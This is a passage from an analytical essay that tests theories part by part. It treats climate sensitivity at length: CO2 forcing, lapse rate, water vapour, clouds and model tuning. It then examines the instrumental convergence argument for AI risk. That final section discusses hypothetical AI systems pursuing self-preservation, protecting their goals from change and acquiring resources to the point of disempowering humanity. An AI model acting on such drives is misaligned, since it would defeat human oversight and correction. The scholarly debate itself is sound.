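Feldman, Collins and colleagues, in *Observational determination of surface radiative forcing by CO2 from 2000 to 2010* (2015), found a way to do this from the ground. They used two upward-facing instruments that recorded the infrared coming down from the sky every eight minutes. The instruments were at US Department of Energy research sites, one on the Great Plains and the other on the north coast of Alaska. CO2 rose by 22 parts per million during the study, but the spectra depended much more on the air's temperature and humidity than on CO2, and both had their own trends.

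Weather balloons launched from the sites two to four times a day measured the temperature and humidity at each height. The team fed these measurements into a line-by-line calculation and held CO2 at 370 parts per million, its level in 2000. This gave the spectrum that should have reached the ground in the same weather if CO2 had not risen. They then subtracted it from the spectrum that the instrument had recorded at that time. Since the weather was the same in both, most of the difference should come from the added CO2.

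The remainder grew over the decade in the CO2 bands. The team would have expected a drifting instrument or an error in the balloon data to produce trends at other wavelengths too. Summed over the spectrum, the increase was 0.2 watts per square metre per decade at both sites, with an uncertainty of 0.06 on the plains and 0.07 in Alaska. The remainder also rose and fell with the seasons, as plants took up CO2 in spring and released it in autumn.

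This is close to an ideal part-by-part test, because the method removes the effect of any warming of the air before estimating the effect of CO2. But the figure is for clear skies. Feldman and colleagues estimated that including cloudy skies would make the effect about a quarter smaller, though the difference was not statistically significant. The figure is also for forcing at the surface, which is smaller than the forcing higher up that climate scientists normally use to predict warming. Finally, the result is a measurement minus a calculation, so it depends on the calculation being right for everything except CO2. To support the calculation, the team showed that the calculated spectra matched the measured ones better when they used the real CO2 levels.

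Absorption therefore meets all four conditions about as well as anything in climate science, at least for clear air.

### Why air gets colder with height

In the example with 100 units, the layer reduced the outgoing radiation only because it was colder than the ground. If it had been as warm as the ground, it would have let through 60 units and emitted 40 before the CO2 was added, and let through 50 and emitted 50 afterwards, for a total of 100 both times. When a reader asked about this, raypierre agreed that without a lapse rate there would basically be no greenhouse effect.

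We can work out the lapse rate of dry air from gravity and one property of air. Imagine a kilogram of air rising by a small height Δz without gaining or losing heat. The pressure falls because there is less air above, and the change is

Δp = −ρgΔz,

where ρ is the density of the air and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. As the pressure falls, the air expands and pushes its surroundings outwards. This takes energy, and with no heat coming in, the energy has to come from the air itself. For a gas, the resulting change in temperature is given by

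cₚΔT = Δp/ρ,

where cₚ is the heat capacity of air at constant pressure, about 1,004 joules per kilogram per degree. If we put the first equation into the second, the density cancels out:

ΔT/Δz = −g/cₚ ≈ −9.8 °C per kilometre.

The real atmosphere's average of 6.5 °C per kilometre is lower than the dry rate mainly because of condensation. When moist air cools enough, some of its water vapour turns into droplets, releasing about 2,500 joules per gram. Suppose 1.5 grams condense in our kilogram of air as it rises one kilometre. Without condensation, the air would lose 9,810 joules. Condensation gives back 3,750 of them, so the air cools by 6.0 °C instead of 9.8. Warm tropical air near the ground contains so much vapour that it may cool by only about 4 °C per kilometre, while very cold air contains so little that it cools at close to the dry rate.

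The lapse rate easily meets the first three conditions. Anyone can measure g, cₚ and the heat of condensation in a laboratory, the equations specify how to combine them, and balloon measurements confirm that temperature falls with height much as the equations predict. The match isn't exact everywhere, because real air also mixes with its surroundings and exchanges radiation.

Present-day measurements of the lapse rate are harder to apply to a warmer climate, because the lapse rate should change as the planet warms. Warmer air carries more vapour upwards, where it condenses and releases more heat. In the tropics, the air ten or so kilometres above the ground should therefore warm roughly twice as much as the surface. This helps the planet lose heat and offsets some of the warming. Scientists have disputed for more than 30 years whether the upper air has warmed faster than the surface.

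### The dispute over satellite temperatures

Since late 1978, satellites have measured microwaves emitted by oxygen in the air, whose intensity depends on the air's temperature. John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville turned these data into a temperature record for the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. In the 1990s their record showed little or no warming, while surface thermometers showed warming. If their record was right, there was an error in either the surface data or the theory of how the lapse rate changes.

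The satellite record turned out to have serious errors. Frank Wentz and Matthias Schabel showed in 1998 that the satellites had been slowly losing height, which changed the angle at which they viewed the air and made the air appear to be cooling. The time of day at which each satellite passed over a given place also drifted from year to year. The Alabama group had tried to correct for this, but in 2005 Carl Mears and Wentz found that the correction had the wrong sign in the tropics. Christy and Spencer accepted the finding, and their global trend rose from about 0.09 to 0.12 °C per decade. The record was also distorted because one of the main satellite channels picks up some radiation from the stratosphere, the layer above, which had been cooling.

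The balloon record had problems too. Sunlight heats the thermometer on a balloon and makes its readings too high. Over the years manufacturers shielded the instruments better, which reduced this error. Steven Sherwood and colleagues reported in 2005 that the change had introduced a false cooling into the daytime data, especially in the tropics.

These corrections reduced the disagreement but did not end it. In *Pervasive Warming Bias in CMIP6 Tropospheric Layers* (2020), Ross McKitrick and Christy compared 38 recent climate models with satellite and balloon data for 1979 to 2014. Every model's troposphere warmed faster than the observed one, both globally and in the tropics. Dann Mitchell and colleagues also found too much warming in the newer models that year, and linked it to excessive surface warming in those models. Stephen Po-Chedley and colleagues argued in 2021 that natural variations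 in the Pacific explain part of the gap.

Mitchell's result matters for judging the lapse rate separately. If a model's surface warms too much, its upper air will too, even if the model has the relation between the two right and the error lies elsewhere. The ratio of upper-air warming to surface warming is a better test of the lapse rate. Benjamin Santer and colleagues found in 2005 that models and observations agreed on this ratio for changes from month to month and year to year, when the whole tropics warm and cool with events such as El Niño. Over decades, several of the observed records gave a lower ratio than the models.

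The short-term agreement is good evidence that the physics of condensation works as expected, and it does not rely on observing long-term warming. Satellite instruments are also more reliable over a few months than over several decades, because slow drifts have less time to build up.

It is still unclear which long-term record is best. Santer and colleagues suggested in 2021 that some satellite records may show too little warming, because they did not fit with other observed changes in the way models predict. This may be right, but it uses models to judge the data, so the data cannot then serve as an independent test of those models. In 2023, Cheng-Zhi Zou and colleagues at the US agency NOAA published a rebuilt record with noticeably less warming in the middle of the troposphere than their previous version. The lapse rate is among the best-understood parts of the greenhouse mechanism, but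 how much it has changed in the tropics since 1979 remains uncertain.

### How much water vapour warm air takes up

If you put water in a closed container, some of it evaporates until the air above can take no more. The vapour's pressure at that point is the saturation pressure, e. It rises with temperature according to the Clausius–Clapeyron equation:

(1/e)(de/dT) = L/(RT²).

L is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, about 2.5 million joules, and R is a constant for water vapour, 461 joules per kilogram per degree. At 15 °C, or 288 K, the right-hand side is 0.065, so the saturation pressure rises by 6.5% for each degree of warming. At 5 °C it rises by 7%. People have confirmed these values many times in laboratories.

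But the saturation pressure is only an upper limit, and most air contains less vapour. Relative humidity is the amount of vapour in the air as a percentage of that limit. If it stays the same as the planet warms, the amount of vapour will also rise by about 7% per degree. Early climate modellers assumed that relative humidity would stay the same, but no equation guarantees it, because winds and storms determine how much vapour reaches the upper air and how much falls out as rain first. In 1990 the meteorologist Richard Lindzen argued that warming might even dry the upper troposphere. Vapour there has an unusually large effect on how much heat escapes to space, so if he was right, the feedback could be much weaker than in the models.

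To test the water vapour feedback in the real atmosphere, scientists needed something to change the temperature of the whole planet. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines and put a large amount of sulphur gas into the stratosphere. The gas formed tiny particles that spread around the world and reflected sunlight, which cooled the planet. If warming adds water vapour to the air, cooling should remove it, and *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo* (Soden, Wetherald and colleagues, 2002) used the eruption to test this.

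Satellites showed that the lower troposphere cooled by about 0.5 °C in the 18 months after the eruption. Over the same period, total water vapour fell by about 3%, or 6% per degree of cooling. That is close to the drop expected if relative humidity stayed constant.

Measurements of the upper troposphere were less reliable. Two sets of data showed drying but differed on its size and on how quickly the vapour came back. So Soden and colleagues looked directly at the radiation reaching the satellites at a wavelength of 6.7 microns, where water vapour absorbs strongly. Cooler air emits less at this wavelength, but drier air lets more radiation from lower, warmer levels reach the satellite. If relative humidity stays the same, the two effects nearly cancel. If the upper air had cooled without losing any vapour, the temperature inferred from this radiation would have fallen by about 0.8 °C, more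 than twice the drop the satellites recorded.

The team then asked how much the drying had added to the cooling. They ran a climate model with and without the volcanic particles and took the difference as the effect of the eruption. They checked that the particles changed the model's sunlight and infrared by about as much as satellites had observed. Then they repeated the runs with the water vapour feedback switched off, by preventing changes in water vapour from affecting the model's infrared radiation.

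| Average global cooling, June 1991 to December 1995 | °C |
|---|---|
| Observed | 0.30 |
| Model with water vapour feedback | 0.31 |
| Model without water vapour feedback | 0.19 |

After the team removed the influence of El Niño, the observed cooling was 0.33 ± 0.03 °C. The feedback made the model's cooling about 60% larger, and the model could not match the observations without it.

The satellite data on drying test one part of the mechanism, because they measure water vapour itself. The comparison in the table is closer to model fit, because it depends on the whole model responding correctly. Soden and colleagues admit that another process, such as a change in clouds, could in principle have strengthened the cooling instead, but they consider this less likely because the model predicted the observed drying. They also say that Pinatubo is not a perfect stand-in for global warming. The particles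 acted mainly on sunlight, whereas CO2 acts on infrared, and the cooling lasted only a few years.

Andrew Dessler and colleagues used smaller natural changes in *Water-vapor climate feedback inferred from climate fluctuations, 2003–2008* (2008). The Earth's average surface temperature varied by about 0.6 °C in those years, while a NASA satellite instrument measured humidity at different heights. Vapour increased with temperature through most of the troposphere, though it decreased in some regions. Average relative humidity stayed nearly constant at most heights. The team calculated from these changes that the extra vapour keeps in about 2 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, which is similar to the figure from climate models.

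So scientists have tested the water vapour feedback in the atmosphere, with the help of models, rather than in a laboratory. The amount of vapour can be measured, and both teams measured how it responds without relying on the long-term warming that the greenhouse mechanism predicts. They also had a reasonable combination rule, since vapour's effect on radiation is calculated in the same kind of way as that of CO2.

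Transfer is the weakest of the four conditions here. As Soden's team had already explained in 2002, the year-to-year fluctuations used in studies like Dessler's have different causes from warming by CO2 and affect some regions much more than others. Pinatubo changed temperatures more evenly, but it caused cooling. Still, the two studies used different satellite data and examined different causes of temperature change, and both found that relative humidity stayed roughly constant. If that result were badly wrong, each study would probably need a separate explanation for the error.

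## How the parts combine, and which resist separate measurement

Absorption, the lapse rate and water vapour all affect how much energy the Earth loses to space. The combination rule for the greenhouse mechanism adds up these effects in watts per square metre and turns the total into degrees:

ΔT = F/λ.

F is the radiative forcing. λ is the extra energy each square metre of the planet loses for every degree of surface warming, after allowing for everything else the warming changes. The planet stops warming when the extra loss equals F, and ΔT is the warming at that point. If F is the forcing from a doubling of CO2, climate scientists call ΔT the *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, which by convention leaves out the slow response of the ice sheets.

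### From watts to degrees

A simple formula comes close to the results of line-by-line calculations for CO2:

F = 5.35 ln(C/C₀),

where C₀ and C are the concentrations before and after the increase. For a doubling, ln 2 is 0.69 and F is about 3.7 watts per square metre. The formula has a logarithm in it because each doubling makes roughly the same extra width of the spectrum opaque. Going from 280 to 560 parts per million therefore has about the same effect as going from 560 to 1,120.

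To find λ, we can start with a planet that warms by the same amount at every height while nothing else changes. Scientists call its extra energy loss the Planck response. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the IPCC's sixth assessment, gives a quick way to estimate it. Ground at 288 K emits about 5.4 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming, according to the σT⁴ formula. The atmosphere reduces the energy leaving the planet to about 60% of what the surface emits, so the loss to space rises by about 3.3 watts per square metre. More careful calculations give 3.22. Without feedbacks, doubling CO2 would warm the Earth by 3.7/3.22, or about 1.15 °C.

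Extra water vapour makes λ smaller, though the change in the lapse rate partly offsets this. Together they keep in 1.30 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, which is 0.4 of the Planck response. So the first 1.2 °C of warming leads to about another 0.5 °C, that 0.5 °C leads to another 0.2 °C, and so on. The total is 1.2/(1 − 0.4), or about 2 °C.

Manabe and Wetherald got a similar answer in 1967 from a computer model of a single column of air. They calculated the radiation at each height, and wherever radiation alone would have made the temperature fall by more than 6.5 °C per kilometre, they assumed rising air would bring it back to that rate. With clouds fixed, raising CO2 from 300 to 600 parts per million warmed the surface by about 1.3 °C if the amount of water vapour was also fixed, and by about 2.4 °C if relative humidity was fixed instead. They did not need a record of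 global warming for this calculation. The cooling after Pinatubo later helped to test the assumption of constant relative humidity.

Here are the feedback values from Forster and colleagues, in watts per square metre per degree. A positive value means the feedback keeps energy in. The ranges are the IPCC's "very likely" ranges, meaning a probability of about 90%. The last column shows the formula's result after adding each feedback in turn.

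| Feedback added | Strength | Very likely range | Warming so far (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.2 |
| Water vapour and lapse rate | 1.30 | 1.1 to 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Snow and ice | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 2.5 |
| Clouds | 0.42 | −0.10 to 0.94 | 3.4 |
| Vegetation and air chemistry | −0.01 | −0.27 to 0.25 | 3.4 |

The table uses a forcing of 3.93 instead of the older 3.7. The newer figure includes the quick changes in air temperature, water vapour and clouds that CO2 causes before the surface warms.

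The feedbacks add up in watts but not in degrees. In the table, clouds add 0.9 °C because they come after other feedbacks that have already made λ small. If they were the only feedback, they would add 0.2 °C. So the warming due to clouds has no single value in degrees, even if we know every number in the table.

Warming melts bright snow and ice and exposes darker surfaces, which absorb more sunlight and add to the warming. Researchers can estimate part of this feedback from the retreat of northern snow each spring. Across climate models, the strength of this seasonal effect closely tracks the strength of the feedback over a century. Forster and colleagues describe a study that kept only the eight models whose seasonal effect matched observations. The average estimate for northern snow stayed the same, but the spread between models fell by half. The method relies on models to extrapolate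 from spring to a century of warming, but the seasonal measurement doesn't depend on any long-term trend.

### Clouds

Clouds cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They also warm it, because they absorb infrared from below and emit less to space from their cold tops. The balance depends on the clouds' height and thickness, so to find the feedback we need to know which clouds a warmer planet would have. People can study in a laboratory how droplets form and scatter light, but not how much of the Pacific will be overcast, because that depends on where air rises and sinks around the whole globe.

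Forster and colleagues deal with this by dividing clouds into seven groups, estimating a feedback for each, and adding the results. Some of these estimates have good support. As the planet warms, for example, the tops of high tropical clouds should rise but stay at about the same temperature. The ground then emits more energy but the cloud tops do not, so less of the extra energy escapes. Satellites have detected the rise, though not in every study. Over the Southern Ocean, warming replaces some ice clouds with liquid ones, which reflect more sunlight because their particles are smaller and much more numerous. That feedback is slightly negative, at −0.03.

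The wide tops of tropical storm clouds are the hardest group to estimate. Warming may shrink the area they cover, but scientists have little confidence in the size of this effect. This group contributes more than any other to the uncertainty about clouds as a whole. Adding up the groups also assumes that errors in one are unrelated to errors in another. This may be false, since a slower tropical circulation could change high and low clouds together.

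The uncertainty about clouds strongly affects the warming estimate. With everything else in the table at its central value, doubling CO2 causes 2.3 °C of warming if cloud feedback is at the bottom of its range and 6.1 °C if it is at the top. The upper figure is further from the central estimate of 3.4 °C because λ is in the denominator, so the same change in λ has a larger effect on warming when λ is small.

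Another approach is to measure the total effect of clouds from space. One estimate from satellite and weather data for 2000 to 2010 gave a feedback of 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.7. This agrees with the table but is too uncertain to show even whether the feedback is positive.

A longer record would not necessarily solve the problem, because cloud feedback depends on where the warming happens. In the western tropical Pacific, air rises from the warm ocean and spreads its heat through the upper air across the tropics. In the eastern Pacific, air sinks over cooler water, and warm air above cool air acts as a lid that helps low clouds persist. Since 1980 the west has warmed while parts of the east have cooled. The lid has strengthened, and low cloud has increased over the eastern Pacific even though the world as a whole has warmed.

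Scientists expect the eastern Pacific to warm more eventually, which would weaken the lid and reduce the cloud. If so, a cloud feedback measured over recent decades would be a poor estimate of the long-run feedback and might even have the wrong sign. The measurement would then fail transfer, the last of the four conditions for a part-by-part test. Forster and colleagues have high confidence that the feedbacks will become more amplifying as the pattern of warming changes, but low confidence that this will happen within this century. They estimate the change at 0 to 1 watt per square metre per degree. A change of 1 would be very large, since their central estimate of λ is only 1.16.

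Better measurements of one type of cloud have also made some models worse overall. Many older models had too little liquid water in cold clouds, so warming brightened their clouds too much. Modellers corrected this using satellite data, and some of the corrected models became more sensitive to CO2. A few warmed by more than 5 °C for a doubling of CO2. Some of these very sensitive models match recent warming and past climates less well than other models do. The old error may have been hiding another one, which is the sort of entanglement that holists about climate models worry about.

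### Different ways to divide the feedbacks

Water vapour and the lapse rate share a row in the table because scientists know their combined feedback better than either part, even though they can measure the two separately. In climate models, the water vapour feedback averages 1.77 and the lapse-rate feedback averages −0.50, each with a standard deviation of 0.20. Their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.10, compared with about 0.28 if the two varied independently.

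Differences between models in the lapse-rate and water vapour feedbacks largely cancel because the two feedbacks depend on some of the same air. If one model warms the upper tropical air more than another does, that air emits more to space, which makes the model's lapse-rate feedback more negative. But if relative humidity stays the same, the warmer air also holds more vapour, which makes the model's water vapour feedback more positive.

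In 2012 Isaac Held and Karen Shell proposed another way to divide the same total. They asked what would happen if the air warmed equally at every height and relative humidity stayed constant, so that vapour increased as the Clausius–Clapeyron equation predicts. Then they added the effect of a changing lapse rate, still at constant relative humidity, and finally the effect of any change in relative humidity. Forster and colleagues give values for both divisions:

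| Division | Part | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Water vapour | 1.77 | 0.20 |
| Usual | Lapse rate | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Held and Shell | Vapour with uniform warming | 1.36 | 0.04 |
| Held and Shell | Lapse rate at constant relative humidity | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| Held and Shell | Change in relative humidity | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Both divisions add up to about 1.3, but they give very different impressions of what scientists know. The usual one has two large, uncertain feedbacks that oppose each other, while Held and Shell's has one large feedback that is known precisely and two small ones.

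So the list of parts is partly a convention, and a lapse-rate feedback of −0.5 is meaningful only if we know which list is being used. The choice still isn't arbitrary, because some divisions are more useful than others. Dividing Simon's building into rooms was useful because little heat passed between them. Held and Shell's division is useful for a similar reason, since it removes most of the cancellation between the parts. It also matches the tests better, because the studies of Pinatubo and of later fluctuations both tested whether relative humidity stays constant.

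Other feedbacks overlap too, and nobody has found an equally neat way to separate them. When Arctic sea ice melts, the darker ocean absorbs more sunlight, but low clouds can form over the open water and block some of that sunlight. Adding up the spread of each feedback across models as though the feedbacks were independent gives a total spread 17% wider than the models actually have. Forster and colleagues think scientists don't yet understand these links well enough to correct for them, so they treat the feedbacks as independent and accept a wider range.

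### Tuning

Global climate models contain some quantities that nobody has measured well. Modellers often tune, or calibrate, these quantities by choosing values that make the model's output match observations. A common example is the effect of aerosols, small particles in the air, many of them from industry. They reflect sunlight and change clouds, and overall they cool the planet.

Greenhouse gases have produced a forcing of about 3.8 watts per square metre since 1750, and aerosols have cancelled somewhere between 0.4 and 1.7 of it. Other things being equal, a model with the strongest aerosol cooling in that range needs a climate sensitivity about 60% higher than a model with the weakest to produce the same warming. Something like this seems to happen in practice, since warming from 1850 to the present is not correlated with climate sensitivity across models, partly because many of the more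 sensitive models also have strong aerosol cooling. A model can therefore match the temperature record despite two errors that cancel, as in the example of the two rooms.

Many climate scientists conclude that data used to tune a model cannot also support it. David Randall and Richard Wood took this view in a 2007 publication on evaluating climate models. Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, argue that this view is far from obviously true. They take a Bayesian approach, in which evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first.

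Suppose that models A and B each have one adjustable quantity with four possible values, all equally plausible at the start. Under A's four values, the observed temperatures have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Under B's, they have probabilities of 0.4, 0, 0 and 0. A modeller would choose the first value in both cases, and the two tuned models would then fit equally well. But averaged over the four values, the probability is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, because B can produce the observed temperatures at only one value. The data used to tune the models therefore also favour A by two to one.

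Some starting values may be more plausible than others. If B could match the record only with an aerosol effect that physicists had independent reasons to doubt, that would count against B, however close the match.

Steele and Werndl show that climate scientists already reason this way. In 2002 Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann compared models that included only human influences with models that included both human and natural ones. They tried many combinations of aerosol forcing and climate sensitivity. The models that best matched past temperatures all included both kinds of influence, and these matches narrowed the possible range of aerosol forcing from between 0 and −3 to between 0 and −1.5. Harvey and Kaufmann therefore used the same temperature records to estimate the aerosol forcing and to support one type of model over the other.

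The philosopher John Worrall argues that when scientists use data to fix a value within a general theory, the data support the version of the theory with that value but not the general theory itself. Steele and Werndl agree for cases where everyone already accepts the general theory, because its probability cannot go any higher. They think Worrall's claim is wrong as a general rule, and the example with A and B seems to show why.

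They also describe cases where past data would give a model little or no support, whether or not modellers had used the data for tuning. The data may already have influenced which models people took seriously, and counting them again would then be a mistake. Past temperatures may also be a poor guide to a future climate unlike any on record. And even if the data favour one model over another, both could be worse than a model nobody has thought of. To rule this out, we would need to know how probable the data are if every known model is wrong, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate that.

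Steele and Werndl's argument convincingly explains how evidence supports whole models, but it doesn't make tuning a test of the individual parts. If modellers choose an aerosol value because it reproduces the observed warming, they have not measured that value independently of the warming. The tuned model can still deserve more confidence than its rivals, but it could not have been tuned this way before the warming happened.

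### How much the parts can settle

When Forster and colleagues calculate climate sensitivity from the forcing and feedbacks alone, they get a central estimate of 3.4 °C. The likely range, with a probability of about two-thirds, is 2.5 to 5.1 °C, and the very likely range is 2.1 to 7.7 °C. Uncertainty about the feedbacks contributes about three times as much to this spread as uncertainty about the forcing. This calculation is the closest thing climate science has to a prediction built from separately studied parts, although some of the feedback estimates rely on global models or on trends observed over recent decades.

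They then use evidence from the climate as a whole, such as the warming that has already happened. Between the late nineteenth century and 2006–2019, the Earth warmed by about 1.03 °C under an added forcing of 2.20 watts per square metre. Of that forcing, 0.59 was still heating the planet, mostly the oceans, so the warming had balanced the other 1.61. At that ratio, the 3.93 watts from doubled CO2 corresponds to about 2.5 °C. This estimate is probably too low, because the pattern of warming so far has favoured low clouds.

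Another method uses the last ice age and warm periods millions of years ago, and gives a central estimate of 3.3 to 3.4 °C. These climates are useful because they had time to come close to equilibrium, though scientists have to infer their temperatures and CO2 levels from indirect evidence.

With all the evidence combined, the best estimate is 3 °C, the likely range is 2.5 to 4 °C, and the very likely range is 2 to 5 °C. Compared with the estimate based on the parts, the lower limit hardly changes, but the upper limit is much lower. Observations of whole climates, past and present, account for much of that drop. Forster and colleagues have only medium confidence in the new upper limit of 5 °C.

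Studying the parts separately therefore established that adding CO2 warms the planet, that the feedbacks together increase the warming, and that doubling CO2 causes a few degrees of warming rather than a few tenths of a degree. It did not give a narrow range. Arrhenius's estimate of 5 to 6 °C is still within the very likely range calculated from the parts, and only the evidence from whole climates makes it look too high.

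## The instrumental convergence argument, premise by premise

The instrumental convergence argument has no agreed list of parts, whereas climate scientists had to decide which feedbacks to list before they could add them up. The argument's best-known statement combines two claims in one sentence, and critics who seem to dispute the same thesis often dispute different steps of it.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

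*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. Omohundro claimed that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A goal-seeking system will tend to model its own workings and improve itself. As it improves, it will tend to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome by how much the system prefers it. Omohundro also expected drives to protect itself and acquire resources, though he discussed some exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

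The clause about counteracting makes Omohundro's claim hard to refute, because if a system shows no sign of protecting itself, a defender can reply that training removed the tendency. Developers do train language models to have some tendencies and not others, so a proper test would have to establish what the system would have done without that training.

Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He listed five things that would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He also gave exceptions. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself, and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent might change its final goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. And an agent that faces equally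 powerful rivals may find no resources left worth taking.

The thesis allows for exceptions, but it is vague because Bostrom doesn't say how wide the range of final goals is, or how much any of the five instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal.

### Thorstad's three claims

Bostrom's sentence goes from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to do, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents." Thorstad splits it at "implying" into two claims. He uses *Goal Realization* for the claim that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and *Goal Pursuit* for the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means.

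Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, so Goal Realization is true of money in his case. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. We therefore can't infer from Goal Realization that he will take money whenever he can.

His third claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, adds that agents would pursue these means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad pursues money in the sense that he hopes to be paid every month. Far fewer people rob banks to get it, and very few seek control of the whole world. Others might well fail if they tried, but most of them don't want that control anyway.

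Each claim requires more conditions than the one before it. The table lists the main conditions and the first claim that requires each. Conceptual questions depend on what we mean by a term, mathematical questions can be settled by proof from stated assumptions, and empirical questions need observation.

| Condition | Claim that first needs it | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| The situation offers means that would help | Goal Realization | Conceptual (what "help" means), mathematical in a model, empirical in an actual case |
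| The system acts on goals | Goal Pursuit | Conceptual and empirical |
| It recognises that the means would help | Goal Pursuit | Empirical |
| Nothing else it values outweighs them | Goal Pursuit | Empirical, once we have a rule for weighing goals |
| Training has left it with goals people did not intend | Catastrophic Goal Pursuit | Empirical |

Unintended goals appear only in the last row because a system with exactly the goals its developers intended could still pursue some of these means, for example by requesting more computing time to finish a job. But a system that sought to disempower humanity must have unintended goals, unless its developers wanted that outcome.

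### Whether extra resources help

Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Goal Realization is less safe than it looks, though it looks like the safest of the three claims, because we need to know what it means for an action to help with, or "promote", a goal. A natural answer is that the action makes success more likely than it would otherwise be, but then we need to decide what to compare the action with.

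Doing nothing is one candidate. Suppose, though, that a job applicant will get the post only by doing nothing, because any further contact would annoy the employer. Doing nothing can't make success more probable than doing nothing does, so on this definition it doesn't promote the goal, even though it is the only way to get the job. Sharadin finds counterexamples to two other baselines as well. He concludes that anyone who defines promotion by probability should always compare two specific actions. Doing X rather than Y promotes goal G if

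P(G | X) > P(G | Y),

where P(G | X) is the probability of achieving G if the agent does X.

Bostrom's argument now needs a second action to compare with acquiring resources. For almost any goal, acquiring an extreme amount of resources makes success more likely than acquiring none. Sharadin accepts this but doesn't find it frightening, because it only lets us predict what an agent would do if those were its two options. For example, a man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by eating people than by eating poison, but this gives us no reason to avoid him, because he has other things to eat.

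Sharadin thinks many goals do not favour extreme amounts of resources over moderate amounts, which is the preference that would be frightening. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, one dollar is as good as a million. He adds that we could make moderate resources easy for every agent to get, perhaps through a basic income, so that few agents would have to choose between everything and nothing. He also considers a different definition of promotion, based on how closely the world fits the goal, and argues that it doesn't rescue Bostrom's conclusion.

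Bostrom's example of an agent with 32 paperclips suggests a reply to Sharadin. Each time the agent rechecks its count, it makes success slightly more likely. Similarly, a million dollars might help the gum buyer, who could still buy gum after dropping a coin on the way to the shop. If any increase in probability counts as promoting a goal, having extreme rather than moderate resources may promote more goals than Sharadin allows.

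But these increases could be tiny. Suppose one dollar gives the buyer a 99.9% chance of getting the gum, and a million dollars gives 99.99%. If fetching the million carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of arriving after the shop has closed, the buyer is more likely to get the gum by setting off with the dollar. Bostrom avoids this problem by supposing that his agent gives up nothing that matters to it when it gets extra resources. Sharadin suspects that even if such reasons exist, they are extremely weak.

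Sharadin is right that the comparison has to be explicit. We can then measure the difference between two probabilities of success. Whether that difference favours extreme resources for *most* goals is partly a mathematical question, which Turner, Gallow and Tarsney have all worked on.

### Acting on a goal and keeping it

Goal Pursuit requires an agent that acts on goals. Many arguments rely on the more exact assumption that the agent maximises expected utility. For each action, such an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total.

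One reason to expect advanced AI to maximise expected utility is that anyone could exploit a system that didn't. If a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge it a penny for each swap and keep repeating the cycle. The philosopher Adam Bales, whom Thorstad cites, has challenged the idea that avoiding exploitation would require maximising expected utility. Bostrom mentions a related weakness. An agent with inconsistent probabilities could accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, but the inconsistency may do it little harm if it never expects to meet a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet.

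The argument for instrumental convergence could drop the assumption that agents maximise expected utility and still keep much of its force. People are not perfect maximisers, but they still save money and avoid danger. For Goal Pursuit, it may be enough that a system makes plans and usually carries out those that work. The catastrophic version depends more on maximisation, because an agent satisfied with a good enough result would stop checking its 32 paperclips long before it had used up the planet's resources.

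Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its final goals. Goal preservation is one item on Bostrom's list. They reason that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any of its goals.

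Readers debated this in an online thread also called *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One critic adapted an example from the paper, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue, a job that takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish the wall. The critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and can see that she won't get one. The paper's answer to this kind of objection is that while an agent still has a goal, it can't fail at that goal by abandoning it. The critic replied that not taking a necessary means to a goal is itself irrational, whether or not the failure comes later.

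The critic seems to have the stronger argument, at least for agents that care now about what happens later. Other readers explain the difference by how an agent scores the future. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, V₀ the agent's present way of valuing states, and Vₜ the way it will value them at time t. An agent that maximises the expected sum of V₀(sₜ) judges the whole future by its present goal, so it has a reason to protect that goal. An agent that maximises the expected sum of Vₜ(sₜ) judges each moment by the goal it will have then, so it might even prefer to switch to a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

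Southan accepted in the thread that preserving a goal usually makes success more likely, and said that the paper does not predict what agents will do. He also found it plausible that future AI systems will judge the future by their present goals. But he pointed out that this is an extra assumption about what AI will be like, and that the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to apply even to minds unlike anything we know. Tests should therefore focus on how actual systems evaluate changes to their goals, since a definition of rationality can't settle that question.

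### Seeing the means, and weighing them

Few people dispute that a very intelligent agent would notice when money or survival would help it. Bostrom points out that this would not make its particular actions easy to predict, because it might find ways of acquiring resources that no one else has thought of.

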